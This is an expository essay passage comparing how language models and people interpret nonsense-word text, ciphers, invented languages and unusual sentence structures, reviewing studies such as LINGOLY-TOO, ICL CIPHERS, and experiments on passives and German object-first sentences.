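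News stories are a better check. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave Gemini 2.5 Pro part of an article about an American football player on the day the sports network ESPN posted it. The program had left the numerals unchanged, and Gemini correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards". It also recovered a team's one-year, $12 million offer to the player. But it named the wrong teams and reversed the article's argument, turning a warning about years of "relative mediocrity" into praise for "steady growth".

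A new Reddit post gave a similar result. The writer had bought some *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch bacon, and wanted to know if it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a fluent question about whether the flavoring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. With the single word "Netherlands" restored, o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef instead, which is very close. Both versions read equally naturally, so readers can't tell from fluency which translation is right. The instruction not to use placeholders probably makes this worse, because it forces the model to invent details.

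### Only reasoning models do well

Lupyan and Yang report that base models, which have only learned to predict text, can't do the task at all. Models further trained to follow instructions do it badly, and only reasoning models succeed. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1, although the researchers couldn't test Gemini fully because their access was limited.

Base models may have failed because the prompt described the task but included no worked examples, and a base model may continue such a prompt instead of following it. A fairer test of base models would include several passages with their translations. The tendency to continue prompts wouldn't explain why instruction-following models also do badly.

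It is not clear what the reasoning adds. A chain of thought might let a model guess the topic, translate a few words based on that guess, and revise it if the translations don't fit. Lupyan and Yang say they don't know whether models work from the topic down to the words or from small patterns up to the topic.

### Learning what a symbol does

In 1903 the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham offered the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes". A reader can tell that distimming is something a gostak can do to doshes. Carl Muckenhoupt's *The Gostak* (2001) is a text adventure game written entirely in this style. The player types commands and has to learn the vocabulary from the replies. When a command fails, the reply is "That's not a dape I recognise", so the player can guess that a "dape" is a command.

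Language models can't define the game's words in advance unless they look them up online. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas let a model play without help. It tried "Inspect glauds" and "Look glauds", which the game rejected, and then "Vorl glauds", which worked. After ten minutes it correctly defined "dape" as a valid command and guessed that "tunk" meant "strike". Many of its other definitions were vague, such as "to interact with or trigger something". The researchers call the meanings roughly correct but give no score.

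In a more extreme test of how much structure alone can reveal, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues trained a small model in which no character had a fixed meaning (*Lexinvariant Language Models*, 2023). Normally a model represents each token by the same list of numbers every time. Theirs gave every character a new random list for each passage, so it could use only the pattern of repetitions, and "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" were equivalent inputs.

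Such a model behaves as if it were deciphering a substitution code while it reads:

P(next | seen) = Σ over all keys [P(next | seen, if this key is right) × P(this key | seen)]

Each possible key implies a prediction about the next character, and the model gives more weight to the keys that fit the text so far. Suppose a language has only two texts, "babbbb" and "ababab", and the model has seen "aba". This could be the start of "ababab", or of "abaaaa", which is "babbbb" with the letters swapped, so "a" and "b" are equally likely to come next. If the next letter is "b", only "ababab" still fits, and the model can predict the rest.

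After 511 characters of real text, the model had a perplexity of 3.38, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.38 equally likely characters. An ordinary model had a perplexity of 2.00. By the end of a passage, a classifier trained on the model's internal state could recover the cipher key with 99.6% accuracy.

Words are much harder to decipher than characters. Huang and colleagues proved that the amount of text needed to decipher symbols grows roughly in proportion to the number of different symbols, and their model learned far more slowly when it read tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Most words in a short Jabberwockified passage occur only once or twice, so a model can't identify them from repetition. GPT-5.1 must rely mostly on function words, word endings and its knowledge of the world.

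### Separating learning from recall

A model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, tried to measure how much of this is learning and how much is recall of a task from training. They replaced some of the tokens in the prompt with other real tokens in two ways. In the reversible version, "love" might become "today" every time. In the irreversible version, each "love" became a different random word, which left no pattern to learn. The same words stayed unchanged in both versions, so any help from those words should be about equal:

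learning ≈ accuracy on reversible text − accuracy on irreversible text

These are the results for two of the models with 20 examples:

| Task | Score from guessing | Llama 3.1 8B, irreversible | Llama 3.1 8B, reversible | Qwen 2.5, irreversible | Qwen 2.5, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 50% | 58.3% | 63.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| Is this Amazon review positive? | 50% | 64.7% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
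| Which ending fits? | 25% | 29.7% | 31.9% | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| Whom does the pronoun refer to? | 50% | 53.7% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

Four models were tested on four tasks, and they scored higher on the reversible version in 13 of 16 cases. The gaps were mostly small, but on Amazon reviews Llama's gap grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored higher on both kinds of text, and its gap was no larger.

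The gap is good evidence that the models learned something from the examples, but it doesn't show that they decoded the text. A model might learn that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without connecting "today" with "love". Fang and colleagues therefore examined Llama's internals. As Llama read more reversible examples, it began to predict the substitute where the original word would have fitted. They found no such trend in the irreversible version. They call this evidence promising but weak.

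Linguistics Olympiad puzzles are another way to separate learning from recall. A typical puzzle gives sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar. The benchmark LINGOLY contains 1,133 problems from 90 such puzzles set in the UK. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) notes that models had beaten people on several types of puzzle, but that the LINGOLY study still found multi-step reasoning difficult for models that could not rely on memory.

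A model that has read about a puzzle's language can answer without working through the reasoning. To prevent this, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, had experts respell the puzzles without changing the logic of the solution. For instance, the plural ending "-ka" might become "-mo" in every word. A solver working from the examples still needs the same steps, but knowing the real language no longer helps. The benchmark has 1,203 questions with 6,995 parts. Models did markedly worse on the respelled puzzles, and Khouja and colleagues conclude from this that the models had been taking shortcuts on the originals. Some of the drop may instead occur because respelled words can break into less convenient tokens.

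*SynthWorlds* applies the idea to facts about the world. It pairs a collection of texts about real things with another that has the same network of connections but makes real-world knowledge useless.

### Languages that exist only in a prompt

All these tests keep an existing language's structure and change its words. Zimmerman and colleagues invented languages with new rules as well, which models knew only from a description. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen with its thinking mode on and off, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. They had searched training collections and found no sign that the models could have copied the answers.

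One family of rules used letter pairs that are rare in English. The researchers asked for an ordinary story, for an ordinary story after a prompt that listed the rare pairs, or for a story in a new language built from those pairs. The table shows the typical share of rare pairs in the cleaned outputs:

| Request | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
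| Ordinary story, with rare pairs in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Story in the new language | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

Seeing the rare letter pairs had a small effect on the models, but being told to use them had a far larger one. The exception was Llama, which used hardly any rare pairs in any of its stories. If the other models merely repeated whatever was in the prompt, their last two rows would be similar. The test only counts letter pairs, so it can't show whether a story in the new language means anything.

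In the second family, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". One prompt called the extra verb irrelevant, while another also said it should be unrelated in meaning and feel random. With the second prompt, all the models chose verbs less similar to the main verbs, but they also marked fewer verbs correctly. English verbs that occur together usually have related meanings, so choosing less similar verbs meant moving away from a strong pattern in the models' training text.

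The third family required translating from one invented language to another under about 15 rules. In the first language, "-qw" marks the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copies an ending changes the tense. A harder version, with about 17 rules, used mostly digits and punctuation, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt.

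On the easier translation, all five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but copying the original sentence might have done so too. The harder version rules out copying, and there the models differed sharply. Qwen with thinking had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had zero. Some outputs matched the correct answer exactly, and Zimmerman and colleagues single out Qwen with thinking for this.

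Most models did worse at writing in the language of rare letter pairs, which had one main rule, than at adding marked verbs to English, which had two or three, so the number of rules did not fully determine how hard a task was. The best single predictor of a low score was a lack of ordinary English in the output. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models struggle to express familiar functions, such as tense, in unfamiliar forms. They treat this as exploratory because they tested few models and scored the tasks in different ways.

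### What one exact translation can establish

Zimmerman and colleagues aimed to refute what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a language model writes. Because the hypothesis covers all outputs, a single counterexample is enough to refute it, even if such outputs are rare. An exact translation under 17 unfamiliar rules is a good candidate, since the correct string looks like gibberish to anyone who doesn't know the rules.

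But an existence argument doesn't show how often models follow such rules, whether they would do so in another setting, or what mechanism is responsible. Zimmerman and colleagues also say that their results don't demonstrate reasoning or humanlike understanding.

The argument depends on showing that no superficial pattern could have produced the answer. The corpus search and the strange symbols make such a pattern very unlikely, but they can't rule it out completely. The term "superficial" is also vague, and Zimmerman and colleagues accept that there is no sharp line between concrete and abstract patterns. A critic could object that applying 17 rules in order is itself a kind of pattern matching. Zimmerman and colleagues would agree, but would say that this pattern is far more abstract than the hypothesis allows.

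The result is strongest for Qwen with thinking, a model trained to reason. Zimmerman and colleagues extend their conclusion to base models, but the evidence from Llama, the only base model they tested, is much weaker. Llama changed its verbs in the requested direction and did better than random strings on the easier translation, but showed no clear success on the harder one.

### Pattern matching and parrots

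Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept that language models match patterns but reject the claim that they "merely" do so. They draw on construction grammar, which treats a language as a collection of patterns, from fixed idioms to abstract templates such as "someone gave someone something". The nonsense sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" fits a template that could describe countless events. The surrounding sentences fit other templates, and together they rule out most of the possibilities. Given such a context, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

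They compare this to reading a blurred word, which is illegible alone but easy to read in a sentence. They also argue that human thought is less rule-bound than people suppose. For example, most adults can say what makes a number even, but some still mistake 798 for an odd number. They see pattern matching as a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

The weakness of this argument is that the term "pattern matching" covers so much. If it includes both recognizing a novel from its function words and applying a rule about tense, then saying that models match patterns rules out very little. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also say that models can read Jabberwockified text "without any special training". Nobody trained them for this task, but Lupyan and Yang's comparison of models suggests that training in reasoning made the difference. Learning patterns from text may therefore be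 necessary for this skill but not sufficient.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the parrot comparison in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about models such as BERT and GPT-3. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that this claim has survived because nobody defined it clearly, and that it is false on some readings and valid on others.

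The exact translations and the day-old football story are strong evidence against the "stochastic parrot" comparison if it means that models can only recombine familiar wording. These tests don't contradict the comparison as a warning not to infer intelligence from fluent language, and o3's confident question about MSG is a reason to take that warning seriously. Mitchell (2026), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, defends the comparison in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, saying that it was meant to name the mistake of treating fluency as proof of intelligence.

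The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase described models trained only to predict the next token, which are very different from today's. The Jabberwocky results partly support this, since the base models that Lupyan and Yang tested failed completely. But their failure doesn't show that the 2021 description was right about base models, because a model can fail to translate nonsense for many reasons, including being unable to follow the prompt.

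## How well do people handle the same material?

People make more mistakes on this material than most fluent readers would expect. English speakers sometimes confuse who did what in a passive sentence, even though they have known the form since childhood. In one German experiment, adults who had just read a short sentence in their own language did no better than chance on one kind of question about it. Most adults get only a faint idea of what prose written in nonsense words means.

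### Passives and clefts

In 2003 the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira played sentences to listeners and, after each one, asked them to name either the doer of the action or the person or thing it was done to. Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues (2019), in *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember*, give her listeners' accuracy as 93.5% for active sentences and 81.5% for passive sentences that describe plausible events.

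People made these errors more often when the sentence described an implausible event. Chantavarin (2021), in *Examining The Competing Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures*, explains that Ferreira's listeners did worst on implausible passives, such as "The dog was bitten by the man", which many took to mean that the dog did the biting. They also had trouble with object clefts, such as "It was the man the dog bit", which, like fronted sentences, put the object before the subject and verb. Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, replicated the result for passives. Their participants misread sentences like "The angler was caught by the fish" more often than plausible passives or active sentences, whether plausible or not.

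Ferreira's listeners did as well on subject clefts, such as "It was the dog that bit the man", as on plain active sentences. Subject clefts are much rarer than active sentences, so Paolazzi and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that people find a sentence structure hard because it is rare. The difficult sentences all named the doer second.

### Settling for a likely meaning

Ferreira's explanation is that people often understand a sentence only as well as they need to. *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002) points out that older theories assumed a listener builds a complete and accurate representation of every sentence. In *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue that the representation is only good enough for the task at hand.

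On this account, two processes start at the same time. One works out the grammar, which is slow but usually accurate. The other uses quick rules of thumb, such as "the first person mentioned is the doer" and "the likelier event is the one that happened". The two usually agree. When they disagree, the listener follows the grammar if they have enough time and attention, and otherwise may keep the quick answer. For "The dog was bitten by the man", both rules of thumb give the wrong answer, which would explain why such sentences cause the most errors.

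According to a related theory, the noisy-channel model, the same errors are sensible corrections. Speakers make slips and listeners mishear, so a listener who hears something odd may reasonably suspect the speaker meant something else. By Bayes' rule, the better guess is the meaning with the larger product of likelihood (the chance of hearing these words if the speaker intended that meaning) and prior (how common such events are).

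Suppose, with invented numbers, that dogs bite men 100 times as often as men bite dogs, and that one sentence in 1,000 reaches the listener with its roles swapped. For "The dog was bitten by the man", the literal meaning has a relative weight of about 1 × 1 = 1, and the reversed meaning has a weight of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which gives it a probability of about 9%. If one sentence in 50 were swapped, the reversed meaning would have a weight of 0.02 × 100 = 2 and would be the more likely one.

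This is the same calculation that McCoy and colleagues used to explain why GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". But a listener is right to allow for slips, because people make them, whereas a correctly encoded rot-13 message has only one solution. The priors also differ, since a listener's is about which events are likely and a language model's is about which text is likely. "Man bites dog" describes an unlikely event but is a familiar phrase, so the two priors would favor different readings of it.

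Chantavarin tested the role of plausibility in two experiments, one with written sentences and one with spoken ones. When a passive described something odd, people made more errors the more plausible the reversed meaning was. This effect disappeared when both meanings were equally plausible, as in "The customer was thanked by the clerk". Chantavarin concludes that people first commit to one reading and revise it only if it seems wrong, instead of weighing two readings throughout. The noisy-channel calculation could also produce this result, because a listener has little reason to suspect a slip when the literal meaning is already plausible. Under either explanation, the experiments support testing grammar with sentences like the one about the nurse and the pilot.

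### Object-first sentences in German, Danish and Norwegian

German allows a much closer comparison with "The pilot, the nurse has thanked", because German speakers can put the object first without otherwise changing the sentence. "Den Botschafter hat der König erkannt" means that the king recognized the ambassador. The article "den" marks the ambassador as the object and "der" marks the king as the subject, so the sentence has only one reading.

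Bader and Meng (2023), in *Processing noncanonical sentences*, had 60 students read 24 sentences of this kind, half with the subject first and half with the object first. The sentence before each one either mentioned both people, which makes an object-first sentence more natural, or only set the scene. After each sentence, the students answered a question by choosing between the two people, so guessing would give 50% correct. Some questions asked for the doer and others for the person acted on, as in "Wen hat jemand erkannt?" ("Whom did someone recognize?"). A second experiment tested 60 people online, always with a helpful context.

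| Sentence | Question asks for | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject first | The doer | 89% | 91% |
| Object first | The doer | 69% | 78% |
| Object first | The person acted on | 62% | 65% |
| Subject first | The person acted on | 52% | 53% |

When asked who did the action, readers scored 20 points lower on object-first sentences in the first experiment and 13 points lower in the second. Carelessness can't explain this, since they correctly answered about 98% of the questions on unrelated filler sentences.

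The lowest score, however, was for sentences in ordinary order. Bader and Meng suspected that the question was causing errors, because "Wen hat jemand erkannt?" puts the object first, and a reader could understand the sentence but misread the question. In a third experiment, they asked 32 people simpler questions that mentioned nobody else, such as "Wer wurde gefoult?" ("Who was fouled?"). Accuracy rose to 86% for subject-first sentences and 79% for object-first ones, and it no longer depended on which person the question was about. The questions had caused much of the apparent difficulty, but a 7-point gap between the two word orders remained.

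The helpful context made object-first sentences slightly faster to read, mostly in the words just after the fronted phrase, but did not significantly improve accuracy. The context may have been too weak. When Bader and Meng asked other students to choose the better continuation, the students picked the object-first version only 18% of the time, whatever the context. Changing "the ambassador" to "this ambassador" raised the figure from 19% to 38% in a similar test. This fits a count of German Wikipedia text that Bader and Meng cite, in which the object came first in 18% of sentences when it had an ordinary definite article and in 76% when it had a word like "this". Readers of object-first sentences also named the doer correctly more often with "this" (84% of the time instead of 73%), although Bader and Meng treat that improvement as tentative.

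Context made a clearer difference in Danish. Bader and Meng describe an experiment by Kristensen and colleagues on sentences whose first few words fit either subject-first or object-first order. With a neutral context, readers answered 51% of yes-or-no questions about object-first sentences correctly, about what guessing would give. A context that gave a reason for putting the object first raised this to 75%. Scores on subject-first sentences were about 91% in both contexts. So even though Danish speakers put many kinds of phrases first, most readers can fail to understand an isolated object-first sentence if its grammar takes a few words to become clear.

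Norwegian readers have similar trouble. Schunack compared 32 native speakers of Norwegian with 32 Germans who had learned it to an advanced level. Both groups noticed the unusual word order while reading but made many mistakes when asked who did the action. The native speakers erred about as often as the learners.

### Misread or forgotten?

People could make these mistakes while reading a sentence or later, when recalling it to answer the question. The good-enough account implies that passives should take longer to read than active sentences, because the reader often has to overrule a quick first guess. Paolazzi and colleagues measured reading speed and accuracy in four experiments that showed sentences one word at a time, and found that people consistently read passives faster.

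Their explanation is that a passive makes its next words easier to predict. After "The singer was", a reader expects something like a verb, and after "pushed by", a noun phrase. They argue that the mistakes come later. In their fourth experiment, people with weaker verbal working memory tended to show a larger gap in accuracy between passives and actives, but working memory did not predict reading speed. In the first experiment, which used only verbs for events, such as "push", people answered questions about passives as accurately as questions about actives.

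Geraghty, Grillo and Sloggett (2024) got similar results using another measure of reading. For both native speakers and learners of English, passive sentences were harder to process than active ones only when the verb described a state, such as "love". The researchers regard this as inconsistent with the good-enough account.

In the German experiments, readers slowed down at object-first sentences. If their errors came from hasty reading, they should have spent longer on the object-first sentences they went on to answer correctly than on those they got wrong. In Bader and Meng's first experiment, they spent slightly less time on sentences they got right, in either word order. In the second, reading times for right and wrong answers did not reliably differ.

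Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The source of misinterpretation effects*, Weiss, Bader and Meng tracked the eye movements of 32 German speakers and left each sentence on the screen while they answered. Some sentences were implausible, such as "It is said that the mistake corrected the teacher", and either the subject or the object could come first. Plausibility and word order still affected accuracy, much more when people had to name the doer or the thing acted on than when they only had to judge whether the sentence was plausible. People who answered wrongly tended to look back at the first noun, whether or not it was the one they needed. For implausible object-first sentences, people who answered correctly had spent longer reading before they saw the question, as the good-enough account predicts. Weiss and colleagues see hints of rules of thumb in these results, but they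 also say reading time didn't reliably predict accuracy.

Both accounts therefore seem partly right. Readers usually notice an unusual order, but they can lose track of who did what to whom when they have to pick out one person to answer a question. A wrong answer on such a test is weak evidence that the reader never understood the sentence.

### Infants and a made-up verb

Very young children can follow some object-first sentences. In *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants* (2025), Zhu and Gavarró tested 24 infants aged 13 to 21 months, most of whom were not yet combining words. The younger half could say nine words on average.

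The infants heard sentences with an invented verb, "tuān", which meant putting a colander on someone's head. One sentence translates roughly as "The duckling, the bunny tuān-ed it." Two videos played side by side, one with the bunny putting the colander on the duckling and the other with the roles reversed. The infants looked longer at the video that matched the sentence, as did 48 adults. The verb was new and either animal could have done the action, so the infants couldn't have relied on a memorized phrase or on plausibility. If they had always treated the first animal as the doer, they would have looked longer at the wrong video.

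The infants did have some help. The speaker paused after "the duckling", the word "it" referred back to the duckling, and the Mandarin word "ba" marked "it" as the object. English fronting normally has only the pause. Sentences that depart from the usual order also make up about 10% of what adults say to Mandarin-speaking children, so the infants had probably heard a fair number.

Looking time is a much less demanding measure than a question, so this result does not mean that infants outperformed adults. A group can look longer at the right video on average even if many of its members look at the wrong one on many trials. Zhu and Gavarró also excluded 13 other infants, most of them because they looked away or didn't cooperate.

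### What people get from nonsense words

Children also use grammar to guess what a new word means, which psychologists call syntactic bootstrapping. In a 1957 experiment, Roger Brown showed children aged three to five a picture of hands working with a strange material in a strange container. Children tended to take "some sib" as the material, "a sib" as the container and "sibbing" as the action. In 1990 Letitia Naigles found that two-year-olds used the kind of sentence in which they heard the new verb "gorping" to choose between videos of two new actions.

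De Luca and Lupyan point out in *Rapid learning of word meanings from distributional and morpho-syntactic cues* (2019) that these children had a lot of help. Only one word was unfamiliar, and the pictures left few possible meanings. A child could also choose correctly just by working out that "sibbing" was some kind of action.

Adults can infer a little more from grammar alone. Lupyan and Yang cite a 2013 experiment in which the sentence "He lorped it on the molp" brought "put" to mind more readily than "decorated". But "laid", "hung", "stacked" and many other verbs would also fit the sentence.

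De Luca and Lupyan gave adults a much harder task, close to the one GPT-5.1 did with Jabberwockified passages. In their first experiment, 32 people read a children's story of about 600 words, "Why the cricket chirps", with every content word replaced by nonsense. They read it once and couldn't look back. For each of nine nonsense words, they first chose a part of speech and then one of three meanings. They did better on both questions than people who hadn't read the story. For example, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", the replacement for "cricket", while nobody in the other group did.

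"Stronk" was an unusually favorable case. The cricket is the main character and appears 16 times, and when other people read the original story and listed the words they remembered, they listed "cricket" much more often than any other word.

The second experiment varied how much of the story was nonsense. The tested words were now real but very rare, such as "auscult" for "listen", and people chose from nine meanings at once.

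| Other content words replaced by nonsense | Right part of speech | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% |
| 40% | 67% | 60% |
| 60% | 65% | 59% |
| 90% | 53% | 44% |
| 100% | 55% | 45% |
| Did not read the story | 50% | 41% |

People who hadn't read the story scored well above chance, probably because some of them already knew some of the words. Compared with this group, readers of a story that was 60% nonsense learned a good deal, but readers of one that was 90% or 100% nonsense learned nothing measurable.

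In the third experiment, De Luca and Lupyan kept the fully nonsensical story but again asked about part of speech first. The benefit of reading the story returned. People who read it got 50% of meanings right, compared with 39% for people who read a story without the tested words. They suggest that thinking about the part of speech helps people narrow down the meaning. However, when they counted only the answers with the right part of speech, reading the story did not significantly affect the choice of meaning, although it had in the first experiment. So it is uncertain how much people learned beyond whether a word was a noun, a verb or an adjective.

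These readers chose from a list rather than translating the story, which would surely have been much harder. Lupyan and Yang call the models' ability at this task clearly superhuman. They also say that researchers don't yet know how much people can extract from such texts, and that measuring this is an obvious next step.

### Sounds, letters and practice

The scores so far are little guide to how well people do with Pig Latin or ciphers, which require skills that reading doesn't exercise. Pig Latin players move sounds, not letters, and hear the "sh" in "should" as a single sound. Beginners have to work out each word, while people who have played for years can do it without stopping to think. A single score for people would therefore be hard to interpret without information on how much they had practiced.

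People get no such help from sound with ciphers, since "cvybg" is unpronounceable. With paper, a person can write out the alphabet, write a shifted copy underneath and look up each letter, which takes patience but hardly any memory, whatever the shift. Without paper, they have to count through the alphabet while remembering the letters already decoded, so a long word could be difficult even for someone who understands the rule.

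The table shows the measured results for each kind of material and how much practice people had with it. Guessing would give 50% in the Danish and German tests.

| Material | Result | Easier comparison | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English passives, plausible events (Ferreira) | 81.5% | 93.5% for active sentences | Years of ordinary use |
| German object-first sentences, harder questions (Bader and Meng) | 62% to 78% | 52% to 91% for subject-first sentences | Years of use, but less common than subject-first |
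| German object-first sentences, simpler questions (Bader and Meng) | 79% | 86% for subject-first sentences | The same |
| Danish object-first sentences, neutral context (Kristensen and colleagues) | 51% | 75% with a helpful context | Years of ordinary use |
| Mandarin object-first sentences with a new verb (Zhu and Gavarró) | Infants looked longer at the right video | The same for ordinary order | 13 to 21 months of hearing Mandarin |
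| Rare words in a story with 60% nonsense (De Luca and Lupyan) | 59% of meanings | 69% with no nonsense, 41% without reading it | One reading |
| Rare words in a story with 100% nonsense, part of speech asked first (De Luca and Lupyan) | 50% of meanings | 39% without seeing the words in a story | One reading |

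## When is a comparison between models and people unfair?

A comparison is unfair when only one side faces an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, models read tokens where people read letters, and testers often make models answer at once. People can be at a disadvantage too, since nobody has read as much about rot-13 as a language model has. Removing an obstacle sometimes but not always closes the gap between models and people.

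### Tokens and letters

A person who turns "nurse" into "ursenay" can see the "n" and move it. A model may receive "nurse" as a single token that doesn't show its letters, and then has to build "ursenay" out of fragments. In a made-up example, one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) might use "urs", "en" and "ay", while another might use "ur", "sen" and "ay". In either case, the model needs the spelling of "nurse" before it can write even the first fragment.

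McCoy and colleagues accept that letter tasks might seem unfair for this reason, but they conclude from the spelling test described earlier that models can spell their tokens well enough for such tasks to be reasonable.

Even if a model has learned how a word is spelled, using that knowledge can be hard. When it spells out "nurse", it writes one letter at a time, and the letters it has already written are part of its input. To write "urs" in one step, it has to retrieve three letters together and leave out the "n" before them.

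Experiments on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, show how much the form of a question can matter. In results posted on the forum LessWrong, MW and JB found that GPT-J correctly named the first letter of about 97% of tokens. But it did little better than guessing on questions such as "Does the string 'peace' contain the letter 'g'?", because it tended to answer yes to everything. It usually got the same information right when it spelled the word out or listed its letters. MW and JB suspect that writing several letters gives the model several steps to work with.

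They also tested whether GPT-J uses the spelling information that a classifier can find in it. A token reaches the model as a list of numbers, *x*. For each letter of the alphabet, MW and JB found a direction, *w*, that tokens beginning with that letter tend to point toward. They then flipped the part of *x* that lies along *w* and left the rest alone:

*x*′ = *x* − 2 × (*x* · *w* ÷ *w* · *w*) × *w*

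After this change, GPT-J named the wrong first letter for 25% of the sampled tokens. In 91% of those errors, it named another letter of the same word, most often the second. So GPT-J seems to use this information, but it must have had other clues too, because it still named the right letter for the other 75%.

GPT-J is too old to be good evidence of how well the models of 2026 spell. The token problem could explain why a model writes worse Pig Latin than a person, but it is a weaker explanation for a gap between the model's performance in Pig Latin and in Boar Etruscan, because the model has to take apart the same words for both.

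Tokens can favor the model, too. Unicode, the international standard for text, gives every character a number. Adding 118,784 to the numbers for the ordinary letters turns them into symbols from Byzantine musical notation, which hardly anyone can read. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) reports that models decode such text almost perfectly, even without a chain of thought. The post offers a partial explanation, based on how a tokenizer published by OpenAI splits the symbols:

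| Letter | Its number | After the shift | Tokens, by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 97 | 118,881 | 43120, 223, 94 |
| b | 98 | 118,882 | 43120, 223, 95 |
| c | 99 | 118,883 | 43120, 223, 96 |

The first two tokens rarely change, so a model could ignore them and treat the third as the letter. The post's author calls this only a vague hint, because a model doesn't see the numbers of its tokens. Still, how hard a text is depends on the reader, since text that looks unreadable to a person can reach a model divided into letters, while plain English reaches it in chunks that hide them.

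### Instructions and practice

Volunteers in a psychology experiment usually get instructions and an example, and often some practice, while a model may get only one line. Lampinen (2024) raised this problem with research on nested sentences, where people had received training that the models lacked. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite Lampinen's study in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* as showing why researchers need to match conditions carefully for people and models.

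In Hardt's tests on nested clauses, GPT-4 did much better on the deeper sentences when given a few worked examples. A tester who gave it none might have concluded that it couldn't parse those sentences.

But examples can also teach people and models a trick that works only at one depth. A matched test would therefore give both the same few examples and then add some sentences at a depth neither has practiced.

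### Asking for a judgment or measuring a probability

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, and each model judged each one ten times. The sentences covered eight topics, including nested clauses, comparatives and the order of adjectives.

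| Model | Correct overall | Answered "yes" | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci2) | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3 (davinci3) | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |

The last two columns follow from the two before them. If half the sentences are grammatical and every answer is yes or no, then:

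correct on grammatical = correct overall + share of "yes" − 50%

correct on ungrammatical = correct overall − share of "yes" + 50%

The model that looks best on grammatical sentences is the one that answered yes most often. The models were also inconsistent. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers to the same sentence differed from its majority answer. The models ran on default settings, which usually leave some randomness in word choice and may have caused part of this inconsistency. Dentella and colleagues gave the same sentences to 80 people and found a stark contrast with the models, which they took as evidence against treating language models as theories of human language.

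Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests its understanding of the term "grammatically correct" as well as its English. They paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the point of grammar being tested, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and checked which one the GPT-3 models assigned a higher probability.

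On this measure the models were right almost every time, except on center embedding, where people had scored only 47.1% on the original task, slightly worse than guessing. Judging by the models' probabilities, the less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

The original study also questioned people and models differently. People pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while models could write any answer. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the wording that people had seen, the tendency to say yes disappeared in all but davinci2. The two GPT-3 models still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. This is the fairest comparison in the exchange because people and models answered the same question about the same sentences. But the sentences were online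 by then, so the newer models may have seen them.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, sides with the critics and concludes that the negative results "should be strongly qualified". The original team replied that comparing two sentences is easier than judging one alone. People can judge a sentence on its own, so if probability measures grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With the best possible cut-off, the GPT-3 probabilities sorted only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly.

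The reply shows that probability is a poor label for a single sentence. It doesn't show that the models know little grammar, because a sentence's probability also depends on what it says. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with variations on "The moon emerges". The idea can be written roughly as:

P(sentence) = Σ over messages [P(message) × P(sentence | message)]

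Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers mention one moon 1,000 times as often as several, and leave the "s" off the verb once in every 100 sentences. The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" would then appear about ten times as often as the grammatical "The moons emerge". A system with flawless knowledge of grammar would still give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability, so no probability cut-off could accept only the grammatical one. Comparing "The moon emerges" with "The moon emerge" avoids this problem because both sentences express the same message.

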